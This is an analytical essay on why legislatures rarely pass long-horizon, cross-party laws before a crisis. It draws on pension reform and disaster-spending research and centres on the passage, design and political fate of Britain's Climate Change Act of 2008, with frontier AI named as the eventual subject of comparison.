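# Cross-party laws with long horizons passed before a crisis, and the prospects for frontier AI

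## Why lawmakers rarely act before a crisis

Legislatures mostly regulate a dangerous technology or an environmental hazard after it has visibly hurt people. Occasionally, though, rival parties in several countries have passed laws on greenhouse gases, refrigerants, genetic testing or embryo research before any disaster forced them to, and they meant those laws to last for decades. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best-known example. Lawmakers now face the choice of whether to act before a crisis on frontier AI, which here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

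Early laws are rare because they look unattractive to the legislators who must vote for them. The burdens come immediately, as a tax, a lost profit or a line of research that has to stop. The benefit is the prevention of a harm, which voters cannot see and which may come long after the legislators have left office. Today's majority also cannot be sure that the law will last long enough to deliver that benefit. The New Zealand policy scholar Jonathan Boston points out in *Governing for the Future* (2014) that even far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors, who may repeal the law and leave the country with only the burdens.

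### Terms

A law is cross-party, or bipartisan in American usage, if both the main governing party and the main opposition party vote for it. It has a long horizon if lawmakers intend its targets or limits to hold beyond the next two elections. It is binding if it creates a legal duty that a court or regulator can enforce, unlike a pledge or voluntary accord.

That duty may fall on a government or on companies. A duty on government requires ministers to achieve a result, such as a cap on national emissions, but lets them choose how. If they fail, somebody can take them to court, but no company breaks the law until ministers write further rules. A duty on companies applies to them directly, through a licence, a ban or a compulsory test. Legislators may well find a duty on government easier to vote for, because it imposes no immediate costs on any identifiable firm. They then face the hard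 votes later, when ministers have to impose those costs.

A triggering crisis is a sudden event that causes large, visible harm and puts a law on the agenda. Warnings, scientific discoveries and near misses do not count, though they can alarm lawmakers just as much. If they did, almost no law would qualify as passed before a crisis, because something alarming happens in the year or two before nearly every law.

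### Three hurdles

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studies how governments in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States handled pensions, a field in which ministers can see trouble coming decades ahead. He calls a decision to accept costs now for larger social benefits later a "policy investment", and argues that any such decision must overcome three obstacles. The first is electoral risk, because voters have limited attention and notice the cost first. The second is prediction, because the effects of a policy over decades are hard to work out. The third is institutional capacity, because organised interests would rather take something from another group than pay now for a later gain of their own.

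According to Boston, long-term investment is most likely when politicians feel fairly safe electorally, when political elites broadly agree that the policy will pay off and is unlikely to fail, and when the well-organised groups that must bear its cost find it tolerable compared with their alternatives.

Good evidence on the electoral hurdle comes from American disaster spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used county-level data from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, covering every state except Alaska, which does not report votes by county. For each county, they measured federal spending in the three years before the election, separating disaster relief from preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency planning for hurricanes. They controlled for fixed features of each county, such as its exposure to storms, and for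 anything that affected the whole country in a given year. This let them estimate how changes in a county's spending were related to changes in its vote.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share there. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

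The neglected spending appears to have been better value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. By this estimate, about $6.7 million of extra spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. They put the total benefit over all future years at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 per cent interest and defences that lose 6 per cent of their value each year.

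The famous $15 figure deserves some caution. It is an average over projects that governments chose, presumably the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra note. The statistical margin is also wide. Their standard error implies a 95 per cent range of very roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure of $7.37. Even the bottom of that range is above a dollar, though, which is enough for the argument.

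It is unclear whether voters behave this way because they are myopic. They did not respond more strongly to money spent in the year before an election, and they ignored preparedness projects even when one president had both started and finished them. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but relief spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris brought no detectable votes. Almost all preparedness spending is collective too (only 0.4 per cent of it went to individuals), so the data cannot show whether people would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. The benefits of a law to prevent future harm are almost entirely collective. However, these voters did not clearly punish preparedness spending either. Getting no credit for it is a weaker obstacle than losing office, which leaves some room for politicians who have other reasons to act.

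### Who can push the cost onto someone else

Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, examines how governments use that room. He focuses on organised groups, such as employers' federations and trade unions, which watch the distant future far more closely than most voters do. A group that sees a cost coming in thirty years would accept a smaller cost now to avoid it. But it would prefer to make another group bear the cost, and it will do so if its allies in government can arrange this on their own.

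Britain in the mid-1980s fits the argument closely. Margaret Thatcher had a huge majority, a divided opposition and a healthy economy. Her ministers proposed to phase out the state's earnings-related pension and make everyone save in an employer's scheme or a private account instead. Firms that ran their own pension schemes would immediately pay an extra 3 percentage points in payroll tax. In return they would avoid contributions, shared with their workers, that forecasters expected to rise from 2 per cent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 per cent in 2033.

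Employers objected anyway. They could get most of the saving without paying anything if the government cut the pensions of people who would retire decades later, and the government could do this without the consent of the unions or welfare groups that would have fought for those people. The 1986 law did roughly that. Thatcher's government chose to put off the losses even though she faced less pressure from voters than almost any other post-war leader.

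American politicians were in a much weaker position and invested far more. In 1977 the Social Security pension system was close to running out of money. Business groups wanted to cut future benefits. President Carter and the Democratic leaders of the House wanted to add general tax revenue, which would have shifted more of the burden to business and the affluent. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other, and both feared a collapse more than they disliked a compromise. They agreed to raise payroll taxes sharply on both workers and employers, then the largest peacetime tax increase in the country's history. In 1983 a Republican president and a Democratic House went through much the same struggle and passed another package of early tax increases and benefit cuts, which forecasters expected to keep the system solvent until 2060.

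Neither side could shift the cost onto the other, so both paid. This runs against the usual complaint that too many people in Washington can block legislation. If the same is true elsewhere, needing an opponent's votes may help a long-horizon law as well as hinder it. Some burdens are hard to shift even without constitutional checks. Jacobs observes that governments cannot easily redirect the harm from many forms of pollution onto a chosen group.

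An obvious objection is that the American reforms came in an emergency and the British one did not. Jacobs agrees that the emergency mattered, because voters would accept it as an excuse for the pain politicians imposed. But he argues that it cannot explain what they chose, since each coalition first tried to shift the burden and gave up only when it met a veto. His argument is persuasive, though it rests on a handful of episodes. Pensioners had not yet gone unpaid, so on the definition above the emergency was a warning and not a triggering crisis, but it came with a date that everyone believed. Where nobody fears the status quo that much, a system with many vetoes will most likely produce no law.

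### How a policy window opens

Jacobs has less to tell about timing. For that, political scientists usually turn to the American scholar John Kingdon, whose model Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, summarise and test on British climate policy. (Michael Jacobs and Alan Jacobs are different people.) Kingdon pictured three streams that run largely independently of one another:

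- The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to see as demanding action.
- The policy stream contains the solutions that officials, campaigners, businesses and other specialists have been working on, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream contains the national mood, pressure-group campaigns and changes in who holds office.

When a recognised problem, an available solution and the political will to connect them coincide, a policy window opens for a while and a large change can pass. Kingdon called the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs. They may be ministers, officials, researchers or campaigners who have a solution and are waiting for the chance to attach it to a problem.

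A disaster can open a policy window by drawing everyone's attention to a problem at once, and Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event. Kingdon also described how policymakers may notice a problem through indicators, such as a run of worsening measurements, or through feedback that an existing policy is failing. Under his model, lawmakers could therefore pass a law without a crisis if something else held attention long enough.

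Voters usually pay little attention to a risk before a disaster, and even a disaster holds their attention only briefly. In January 2005 California's water department described the flood risk in the Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including many in places that the money would do little to protect. In New Orleans, however, Healy and Malhotra report that concern about flood defences faded fast. Late in 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, which explains some of the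 drop, but hardly all of it.

The policy windows in Kingdon's examples typically closed within months. Carter and Jacobs found one in British climate policy that stayed open for at least four years. They attribute much of this to a "competitive consensus", in which parties agree on a goal and compete to look more committed to it. For a time, rivalry between parties lengthened politicians' horizons, which it normally shortens.

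### Why anyone should believe the law will last

Even after a long-horizon law passes, its success often depends on persuading companies to invest, which they will do only if they expect the law to survive. Economists and political scientists use the term "credible commitment" for a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would harm the promiser.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a firm can spend 100 today on equipment that a new law makes profitable. If the law lasts, the equipment returns 130. If a later government repeals the law, it returns 40. Let *p* be the probability that the law survives. The expected return is then

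130*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 90*p*,

which exceeds 100 only if *p* is greater than 60/90, or two in three. A firm that gives the law an even chance expects to get back 85, and keeps its money.

The law needs a two-in-three chance of lasting as long as the equipment does. If it must get through two elections, with the same independent risk at each, its chance of surviving each one has to be about 82 per cent. Governments can lower the threshold by reducing the firm's loss if the law is repealed. A contract that guaranteed the firm 70 after a repeal, instead of 40, would bring the threshold down to one in two. Governments can also try to raise *p* itself, most obviously by winning the opposition's votes, since the firm then has less reason to fear the next election.

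Firms' expectations about whether a law will last tend to be self-fulfilling. Firms that have invested stand to lose from repeal, so they lobby against it, which makes repeal less likely. Firms that held back have no investment to protect. This is an example of policy feedback, in which a law creates groups, investments or habits that later help preserve or undermine it.

Governments in the United States, Germany and Canada had made earlier investments in the financing of public pensions, but by the 1970s and 1980s all of these had unravelled. Jacobs (2011, introduction to Part III) describes a different end for each. The American arrangement quickly fell to political attack. The German one lasted three decades, until economic distress and political temptation together ended it. In Canada, federal and provincial policymakers left contribution rates unchanged while expenses rose. The Canadian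 case is the most relevant to judging a law's durability, meaning whether it stays in force with its main duties intact after a change of government, because a government can often let an unwanted duty weaken through inaction without holding a vote to repeal it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

With a new technology, lawmakers may not know what to do, even if they have an incentive to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, society can change a technology cheaply, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

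Both sides in any debate about early regulation can use this argument. Those who want to act early stress its second half, that if lawmakers wait for proof, the industry will be too big to change. Those who want to wait stress the first half, that a law written in ignorance will probably forbid the wrong thing. They can add that the policy feedback that protects good laws also entrenches bad ones, so a mistaken rule may stay in force after evidence shows it is wrong. In Jacobs's terms, waiting makes prediction easier but organised interests harder to overcome. Prediction was easier for his pension reformers because actuaries could give Congress an estimate of the Social Security deficit over the next 75 years. No one can produce a comparable estimate for a technology that is still taking shape.

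Which half should count for more depends largely on which mistake would be harder to undo. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That is sensible for a society that expects to be wrong, but it makes commitments less credible, because a parliament that can easily correct a law can also easily gut it. Some legislatures have tried to combine flexibility with commitment by fixing the goal in statute and leaving the means adjustable. They then often create an independent advisory body, preferably one established by statute, whose experts recommend targets or report on progress but do not make the law.

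We have to look to the historical record to see whether such a compromise works, and the obstacles above suggest what to ask about each law. Who agreed to it, and did they do so out of conviction, out of fear of the voters, or because each side could block the other? Who paid, and could they have passed the cost to somebody else? Who advised the legislators, and did both parties trust the advice? Did the law bind a government or companies, and in a federal country, did it override state laws on the same subject (what Americans call preemption)? When the other side took power, did it keep the law, repeal it, or leave it on the books and stop carrying it out?

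## How Britain passed the Climate Change Act of 2008

At the turn of the century, climate policy divided British politicians along party lines. In 1999 Gordon Brown, then Labour's chancellor, proposed a tax on the energy that businesses use. *Institutions for effective climate policymaking* (Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother, 2023) reports that the head of the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' federation, called it "industrial enemy number one". The UK Parliament record for 2000 shows that the Commons backed the tax by 351 votes to 146, and the Conservatives promised to abolish it. Eight years later the Commons passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent, and only three MPs voted against it. Labour was in office both times, and none of the main accounts attributes the change to a disaster.

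### From a summit to a bill

Tony Blair acted before the public showed much interest in climate change. In 2004 he chose it as a theme for Britain's 2005 presidencies of the G8 and the European Union. Press coverage of the subject rose steeply in the run-up to the G8 summit at Gleneagles, Scotland, in July 2005.

That May the campaign group Friends of the Earth had launched the Big Ask, whose one demand was a law setting annual targets for cutting emissions. Celebrities fronted the campaign, and about 130,000 people signed up. In the same month Michael Meacher, a Labour MP and former environment minister, proposed an early day motion calling for a Climate Change Bill that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3 per cent a year. The Commons almost never debates early day motions, but MPs can sign them to show support.

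The motion drew 415 signatures, well over half the House, though three were later withdrawn (UK Parliament, 2005). *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan) credits the motion to the Conservatives, but the parliamentary record lists Meacher as the proposer. His seconders included the former Conservative environment secretary John Gummer, a Liberal Democrat and a Welsh nationalist. Jeremy Corbyn and Michael Gove both signed it.

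MPs risked nothing by signing the motion, and most such motions have no effect. This one fared better because David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005. He wanted to "detoxify" his party's image and made the environment central to that effort, including a much-photographed trip to the Arctic. Ministers were about to decide how far to cut industrial emissions under the EU's emissions trading scheme. Departments had negotiated a range of 4.1 to 8 million tonnes of carbon below the expected level, with the Treasury and the industry department insisting on the low end. In a speech in Oslo in April 2006, Cameron challenged the government to choose the high end.

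David Miliband became environment secretary in May. He was ambitious and wanted to take the issue back from Cameron. Within weeks he persuaded Brown to accept the full 8 million tonnes, about twice what the Treasury had been insisting on.

Business leaders were changing sides too. In July 2006 the Corporate Leaders Group, whose members included Tesco, Unilever and Shell, published a letter to Blair calling for tough emission targets. Carter and Jacobs give several practical reasons for this: firms received valuable emission allowances free under the EU scheme, some hoped to sell green technology, looking green was cheap publicity, and executives thought they could moderate the policy better as supporters than as opponents.

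Cameron signed up to the Big Ask on 1 September. Within six weeks Miliband announced that he would bring in a bill. He said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Cameron's support also helped Miliband with sceptical cabinet colleagues, who no longer had to fear that the opposition would attack them over the bill.

The Stern Review came out that October. Brown had commissioned it from the economist Nicholas Stern, who estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the world economy 5 to 20 per cent of GDP a year, while preventing it would cost about 1 per cent. Cameron and Miliband had already committed themselves by then, but the review widened support for their position. Ministers, opposition parties and business groups began to talk about a "low carbon economy", and in 2007 the CBI, which had bitterly fought the energy tax, published a report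 in favour of stronger targets.

Ministers created some of the outside pressure on themselves. Blair had encouraged the Corporate Leaders Group to write its letter demanding that he act. In December 2005 Brown invited the heads of environmental groups to Downing Street and urged them to organise a mass campaign that would let the government justify a stronger policy. Several of the policy entrepreneurs in this case were therefore leading the government, whereas in Kingdon's model they usually press it from outside.

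### Through Parliament

Miliband gave the drafting to a new Office of Climate Change, staffed from all the main relevant departments, instead of leaving it to his own officials. This weakened the Treasury, which had dominated climate policy together with the industry department. The government published a draft in March 2007 with a target of a 60 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 and a limit on emissions for each five-year period. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation*, the Conservatives and many campaign groups wanted annual targets instead, but did not get them.

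The bill began in the House of Lords that November. In February 2008 a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Redesdale, proposed raising the target from 60 to 80 per cent. Opponents replied that Parliament should first hear from the expert committee the bill would create. Peers rejected the amendment by 150 to 53, according to the official record, UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill [HL]* (2008). Only three Conservatives voted for it.

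The Commons approved the principle of the bill on 9 June by 344 votes to 3. That margin overstates enthusiasm among the Conservatives, then in opposition. ConservativeHome (2008), a website for party activists, reported that the Conservative leadership supported the bill but imposed only a one-line whip, the weakest instruction to attend and vote, because it feared a large rebellion. Colin Challen, a Labour MP, complained two days later that "far less than 33 per cent" of Conservative MPs had voted for the bill. His motion, UK Parliament's *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* (2008), was partisan, but the claim is consistent with the weak whip. Many Conservatives who disliked the bill seem to have stayed away and let it pass.

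Environmental groups also accused the government of severely watering the bill down, Murray reported in *Climate Bill wins first Commons vote*. Two large changes came in October. Brown, by now prime minister, asked for early advice from the expert committee, which was already working in shadow form under Lord Turner, a former head of the CBI. The committee recommended a cut of 80 per cent, at an estimated cost of 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in 2050. Ed Miliband, David's brother and the first secretary of state for energy and climate change, accepted the figure. Zemo's *Government commits to 80% carbon cuts as Climate Change Bill is approved* reports that more than 50 Labour MPs then threatened to rebel because the bill left out aviation and shipping. The government agreed to redraft it so that ministers would have to take those emissions into account when setting limits.

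The final Commons vote took place on 28 October 2008, during a banking crisis that gave MPs an excuse to postpone it. Power Magazine's *UK ministers OK legally binding targets in climate change bill* gives the result as 463 to 3. During the debate Peter Lilley, a Conservative critic of the bill, reasonably asked why nobody had produced a cost-benefit analysis of so large a change. According to a hostile account in The Register (2008), the Deputy Speaker told him to shut up. The bill became law on 26 November.

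### What the Act requires

The Act imposes its main duties on the government, not on companies. It requires that Britain's greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 be at least 80 per cent below their 1990 level. The target covers carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases emitted in Britain, but not gases emitted abroad in making goods that Britain imports.

A target 42 years away would put little pressure on anybody in office, so the Act also requires carbon budgets, which are legal caps on the country's total emissions over five years. The first, for 2008 to 2012, allowed 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 604 million a year. The third, for 2018 to 2022, allowed 2,544 million, or about 509 million a year. A five-year cap lets ministers make up for a hard winter, an economic boom or the temporary closure of a power station. Any of these could have caused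 Britain to miss the annual targets that campaigners wanted.

The process for each budget runs as follows:

- The independent Committee on Climate Change recommends a level, considering among other things the science, the available technology, the effect on the economy and public finances, and fuel poverty.
- Ministers propose a level to Parliament, which votes on it about 12 years before the period starts. If they depart from the committee's advice, they must explain why. (The first three budgets had to be set together in 2009, with less notice.)
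- The responsible minister must then bring forward policies to meet the budget.
- The committee reports to Parliament by the end of each June on whether the country is on track, and the government has to reply by 15 October.

The 12-year gap gives investors some notice, but there is also a political reason for it. An experienced politician told Fankhauser and colleagues that MPs worry less about the short-term effect on their constituents when the law makes them decide so far ahead. By the time a budget takes effect, many of those who voted for it will have left Parliament. The delay therefore makes it easier for legislators to agree to a strict limit, even though such delays normally discourage them from acting early.

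The Act relies on embarrassment in Parliament and on judicial review, in which a court decides whether ministers have acted lawfully. It contains no fines for a government that misses a budget. Fixed dates and numerical caps make a breach easier to prove, but ministers have no firm deadline for publishing their plan once Parliament has set a budget. Fankhauser and colleagues also found the criteria for judging compliance unclear enough to make a legal challenge harder. A court cannot make emissions fall, and the most it could realistically do is order a minister to write a better plan.

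### Parties competing to be greener

Most climate policies soon hurt somebody, through higher bills or a new tax. Carter and Jacobs argue that the main British parties had therefore settled into a "passive consensus", in which all of them did little and none attacked the others for it. After Cameron broke with this, the parties moved to a competitive consensus, in which ministers could expect the opposition to demand more when they proposed something ambitious, and could expect to look out of date if they proposed nothing. Every insider Carter and Jacobs interviewed called the "Cameron effect" critical.

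Only 5 to 10 per cent of the public named the environment as one of the main issues facing Britain between mid-2007 and mid-2010, so the parties were not chasing a large bloc of voters. They competed on the issue because campaign groups pressed them and because Blair, Cameron and both Milibands had come to want a green reputation. In 2006, British party leaders took advantage of the kind of indifference that Healy and Malhotra found among American voters.

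Warnings, rather than a disaster, opened this policy window. Carter and Jacobs single out the Gleneagles summit, the Stern Review and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* as focusing events. Scientific assessments were also worsening, and the government made an embarrassing admission in its 2006 climate programme that it would miss its 2010 target. The window stayed open until at least 2010, partly because the Act required further decisions. The parties also continued to compete over climate policy. After both opposition parties joined campaigners against a proposed coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth in Kent, ministers eventually ruled out new coal plants that did not capture at least part of their carbon.

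The article discloses that Michael Jacobs was Brown's special adviser on climate and energy from 2004 to 2010, and most of its interviewees were also insiders. Because they spent those years watching Cameron, they may well overrate his influence. But the sequence of events supports their account, particularly in the fight over the EU allowances, when an opposition leader named a figure and the government adopted it two months later.

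The evidence that party competition strengthened the bill's text is more mixed. Fankhauser and colleagues argue that it did, and the bill gained a higher target and provisions on aviation and shipping, as well as fuller ones on adapting to a warmer climate. Yet hardly any Conservative peers voted for 80 per cent when they had the chance, and the one change the party had pushed for, annual targets, failed. The 80 per cent figure came from Turner's committee, and Labour's own backbenchers secured the concession on aviation and shipping. At this stage the Conservative leadership helped mostly by not campaigning against the cost when ministers raised the target by a third in the bill's last weeks, during a financial crisis.

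The form of the 2008 law probably mattered as much. The tax of 2000 charged identifiable firms straight away, and 146 MPs voted against it. The 2008 law allowed MPs to vote for a far larger cut in emissions without voting for any tax.

### The decline of coal

Gransaull and colleagues accept that Cameron, the campaigners and the business leaders were the immediate causes of the Act, but argue that their efforts succeeded only because the coal industry, the most dangerous opponent, had already gone. Margaret Thatcher's government defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85, closed pits and privatised electricity, and her successor's government sold off British Coal. Private generators turned to cheaper gas. By 2000, coal's share of electricity had fallen from 65 to 33 per cent, while gas had risen from 1 to 30 per cent. The number of miners fell from 250,000 to 7,000 in the decade after the strike.

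All this changed what politicians believed about climate policy, although none of it was climate policy itself. Officials had forecast that carbon emissions would rise by 20 per cent during the 1990s. Instead, Britain's emissions in 2000 were 13 per cent below their 1990 level, and cutting them began to look cheap. The privatisation law also required electricity suppliers to buy some non-fossil power. Ministers meant this to rescue nuclear plants, but wind and waste-burning projects qualified too, so Britain developed a renewable energy industry that later lobbied for the Act.

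Germany kept its coal industry and had no national climate law until 2019. The Social Democrats had old ties to the mining unions, and Christian Democrats in the mining states also defended the industry. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls this "double representation", meaning that polluters have allies in both the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. In 2015 coal firms, unions and state governments defeated a proposed charge on old coal plants. Coal still supplied 28 per cent of German electricity in 2019, compared with 2 per cent in Britain.

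The comparison helps explain why nobody powerful fought the British bill, but it explains much less about when the bill passed. Coal mining had almost vanished by 1994, yet at the end of that decade employers still fought Brown's energy tax and the parties still split over it. Gransaull and colleagues also go too far in calling coal's decline necessary, at least for a framework law, since Germany passed one while its coal industry was still the largest in Europe. They could fairly answer that Germany's law came a decade after Britain's. Their evidence is limited to two countries and published secondary sources, and Germany differs from Britain in other ways that matter here, such as its federal system, coalition governments and decision to close its nuclear plants. Most likely, the loss of coal reduced resistance to the bill, and rivalry between the parties then determined when it passed.

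The German case also complicates Alan Jacobs's finding about pensions. American employers and workers both paid because each could block an attempt to shift the cost onto the other. In Germany the power to block had the opposite effect, because most of the cost would have fallen on one industry, whose allies could refuse on its behalf. British miners had no such protection. They had borne much of the burden of lower emissions twenty years before the Act, for reasons unrelated to the climate, and MPs in 2008 did not need their consent.

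### Were the targets achievable?

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr objected in 2009 that the Act's targets implied infeasible rates of decarbonisation, meaning cuts in emissions per pound of economic output. To reduce its total emissions by a given percentage, a growing economy has to cut its emissions per pound by a larger percentage.

A rough calculation shows why this is a serious objection. Britain emitted about 809 million tonnes in 1990, so an 80 per cent cut leaves about 162 million in 2050. The first carbon budget allowed an average of 604 million a year, centred on 2010. If *r* is the annual rate of decline over the 40 years between,

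604(1 − *r*)⁴⁰ = 162,

which gives an *r* of about 3.2 per cent. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, emissions per pound of output must fall by about 5.1 per cent every year for four decades. During the 1990s, when generators were replacing coal with gas as fast as they could build the plants, total emissions fell by only about 1.4 per cent a year. That switch was also the easy part, and a country can make it only once.

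Defenders of the Act can reply that a framework law sets a direction and lets governments choose the means. Fankhauser and colleagues stress that governments have considerable leeway over policy, and the Act does not require a particular technology or tax. It even lets ministers count emission cuts that Britain pays for abroad, subject to the committee's advice. Past rates are also a poor guide to what a country can do once it tries to cut emissions, since nobody in the 1990s was closing coal plants to protect the climate.

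The reply that governments are free to choose the means answers anyone who treats the Act as a detailed plan that has to succeed as written. The reply does not show that 5 per cent a year is possible, and that freedom is of little use if no available means is fast enough. The carbon budgets are a better answer because they force a government that is falling behind to face the shortfall every few years, when it can still change its policies, or admit that the target was wrong.

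## What kept the British Act in force, and how party agreement ended

Gordon Brown lost office eighteen months after the Climate Change Act passed. Conservative prime ministers then ran the country for fourteen years, the first five in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. They kept the Act, and in 2019 they made its target stricter. In October 2025, little more than a year into opposition, the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

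### The Climate Change Committee

Admirers of the Act often credit its survival to the Committee on Climate Change, now called the Climate Change Committee. The UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland fund the committee and appoint its chair and five to eight other members. A hostile minister could therefore weaken it without changing the Act, by cutting its budget or leaving seats empty. Fankhauser and colleagues list financial independence for the committee as a possible reform.

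Governments that delegate power to experts usually set the goal themselves and let the experts choose the means. The Treasury, for instance, sets Britain's inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The committee instead advises on the goal, and ministers choose every tax, subsidy and regulation.

Lockwood (2021), in *A hard Act to follow?*, traces this odd arrangement largely to the Treasury, which had been "deeply scarred" by protests over fuel duty in 2000 and wanted a veto over the pace and extent of climate policy. Nobody seriously considered letting the committee set policy. There was some discussion of letting it set the targets, which Cameron had campaigned for, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*, but ministers kept that power too. The Treasury also insisted on the long list of matters the committee must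 weigh, including competitiveness and fuel poverty. The committee responded by publishing four assessments of energy bills between 2008 and 2017.

The committee cannot set a carbon budget, choose a policy or punish a government that ignores it. Even so, ministers of both main parties have set every budget, up to the seventh, at the level the committee recommended. This record may slightly overstate the committee's influence, since it can guess what a government will accept before it writes its advice.

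For their 2018 study, Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 civil servants, special advisers, politicians, business people and policy commentators about how the Act had worked. They concluded that the committee had given the parties an agreed set of facts to argue from, and that the routine of targets, reports and replies kept climate policy on Parliament's agenda. Ministers and officials had also used the Act in debates over airports, shale gas, renewable energy and flooding, but the researchers found it unclear whether the outcomes would have been much different without it. Commitment also varied a good deal between departments.

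Interviews with insiders could hardly settle that question. Fankhauser had himself sat on the committee until 2016, and a foundation that supports ambitious climate policy paid for the study. These ties are a reason to discount the study's favourable findings somewhat, and its unfavourable ones less.

### Keeping the targets, cutting the policies

The first serious fight was over the fourth carbon budget, for 2023 to 2027. The third budget had capped emissions at about 37 per cent below their 1990 level, and the committee recommended about 51 per cent below for the fourth. In 2011 several ministers feared that this would make British industry less competitive. The cabinet accepted the committee's figure on condition that the government review it in 2014, and the review left it unchanged.

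Individual policies fared worse than the Act. When energy prices surged in 2013, Cameron, who had done much to start the parties' green rivalry, demanded that his government "get rid of the green crap". The government moved the cost of energy efficiency programmes from household bills to general taxation. Lockwood writes that a cap on the cost of clean electricity policies also triggered cuts in support for solar and other renewable power in 2015 and very nearly ended the expansion of offshore wind. The Act survived because it ties carbon budgets only loosely to the policies meant to meet them.

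That looseness probably helped the Act to last. A government under pressure over energy bills could drop an unpopular policy and keep the target, so it had no need to repeal the Act. But Fankhauser and colleagues found that investors distinguish between certainty about carbon targets and certainty about policies, and the Act gave them much more certainty about targets. A firm that relied on a subsidy could still lose it, even if the 2050 target was safe.

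The party leaders meanwhile kept endorsing the targets. In February 2015, three months before a general election, Cameron signed a joint pledge with Nick Clegg of the Liberal Democrats and Ed Miliband, by then Labour's leader. They promised to work together to agree carbon budgets under the Act and to end the use of coal power stations that did not capture their carbon.

In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government took the committee's advice and replaced the 80 per cent target with net zero, meaning that by 2050 Britain should emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the atmosphere. The Act lets ministers change the target by order, with Parliament's approval, so May did not need a new bill. This was the high point of party agreement on the climate, but the Commons approved the order without a vote, so no Conservative MP had to go on record in favour. Many Conservative MPs had also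 stayed away from the vote on the Act in 2008.

The law had also been easy to comply with. Britain met the first two carbon budgets comfortably, though the Act was only partly responsible. The committee estimated that policies agreed in the European Union had produced around 40 per cent of the fall in British emissions since 1990. Many of the largest cuts came in electricity as generators gave up coal, and most households had to do little beyond paying for the change. In 2018 Fankhauser and colleagues warned that cuts in harder sectors were still to come.

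### Who would defend the Act?

The same 2018 study concluded that the consensus on climate change had held and that the Act had helped to preserve it. In 2013 Lockwood had questioned whether the Act was creating enough defenders of its own, but by 2021 he expected agreement to continue. Brexit had raised fears that nationalist populists would attack climate policy. Lockwood thought they were unlikely to break the consensus, because Britain no longer had a large coal industry and the businesses that favoured climate action were well organised. These businesses included insurers, who pay for storm and flood damage.

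Four years later the main opposition party promised repeal. Lockwood's analysis helps explain how the agreement could end so quickly. He points out that few people can veto a British party leader's decisions. Cameron used this power to impose his climate policy on Conservative MPs, some of whom were unhappy about it. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader since 2024, has used it to impose the opposite policy. By August 2026 she was blocking supporters of net zero from standing as Conservative candidates at the next general election, as James and Lynch reported in *Tories call Burnham ‘too chicken’ to approve new oil and gas fields*.

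In the American pension settlements of 1977 and 1983, each side could block the other, and each had to make concessions it had tried to avoid. The Conservatives of 2008, by contrast, could not have blocked the Labour government's bill and gave up little to support it, so they had no bargain to lose when they changed their minds.

Businesses that invested because of the Act have lobbied for it, but most do not depend on it directly. A wind farm earns its money from a contract or a subsidy, and its owners would presumably fight much harder for that than for the Act's 2050 target. Firms also have less reason to oppose repeal the more their contracts protect them from its effects.

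Policy feedback was also working against the Act. Industries that use a lot of energy won compensation for carbon costs from 2013, and from 2015 they won compensation for, and then exemption from, the cost of supporting renewable power. This placated some dangerous opponents but left other customers to pay. Lockwood notes that Britain has put more of the cost of climate policy on consumers than on producers. Comparisons with the main political systems that researchers study alongside Britain's would suggest the reverse, since parties in a close two-party contest should fear charging voters. British ministers did fear it, but they still charged voters through electricity bills, so a future opponent could appeal to millions of aggrieved customers.

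### The Conservatives change sides

Badenoch announced the pledge in early October 2025. She promised to "scrap the failed targets" and replace the Act with an energy strategy that put cheap and reliable energy first, according to Henrys, in *Tory plans to scrap Climate Change Act dubbed ‘desperate’ and ’embarrassing’*. Some Conservatives objected, including May, who had legislated for net zero. The policy analyst Jill Rutter told Carbon Brief that Badenoch was rejecting a Conservative "inheritance" on the climate going back to Margaret Thatcher.

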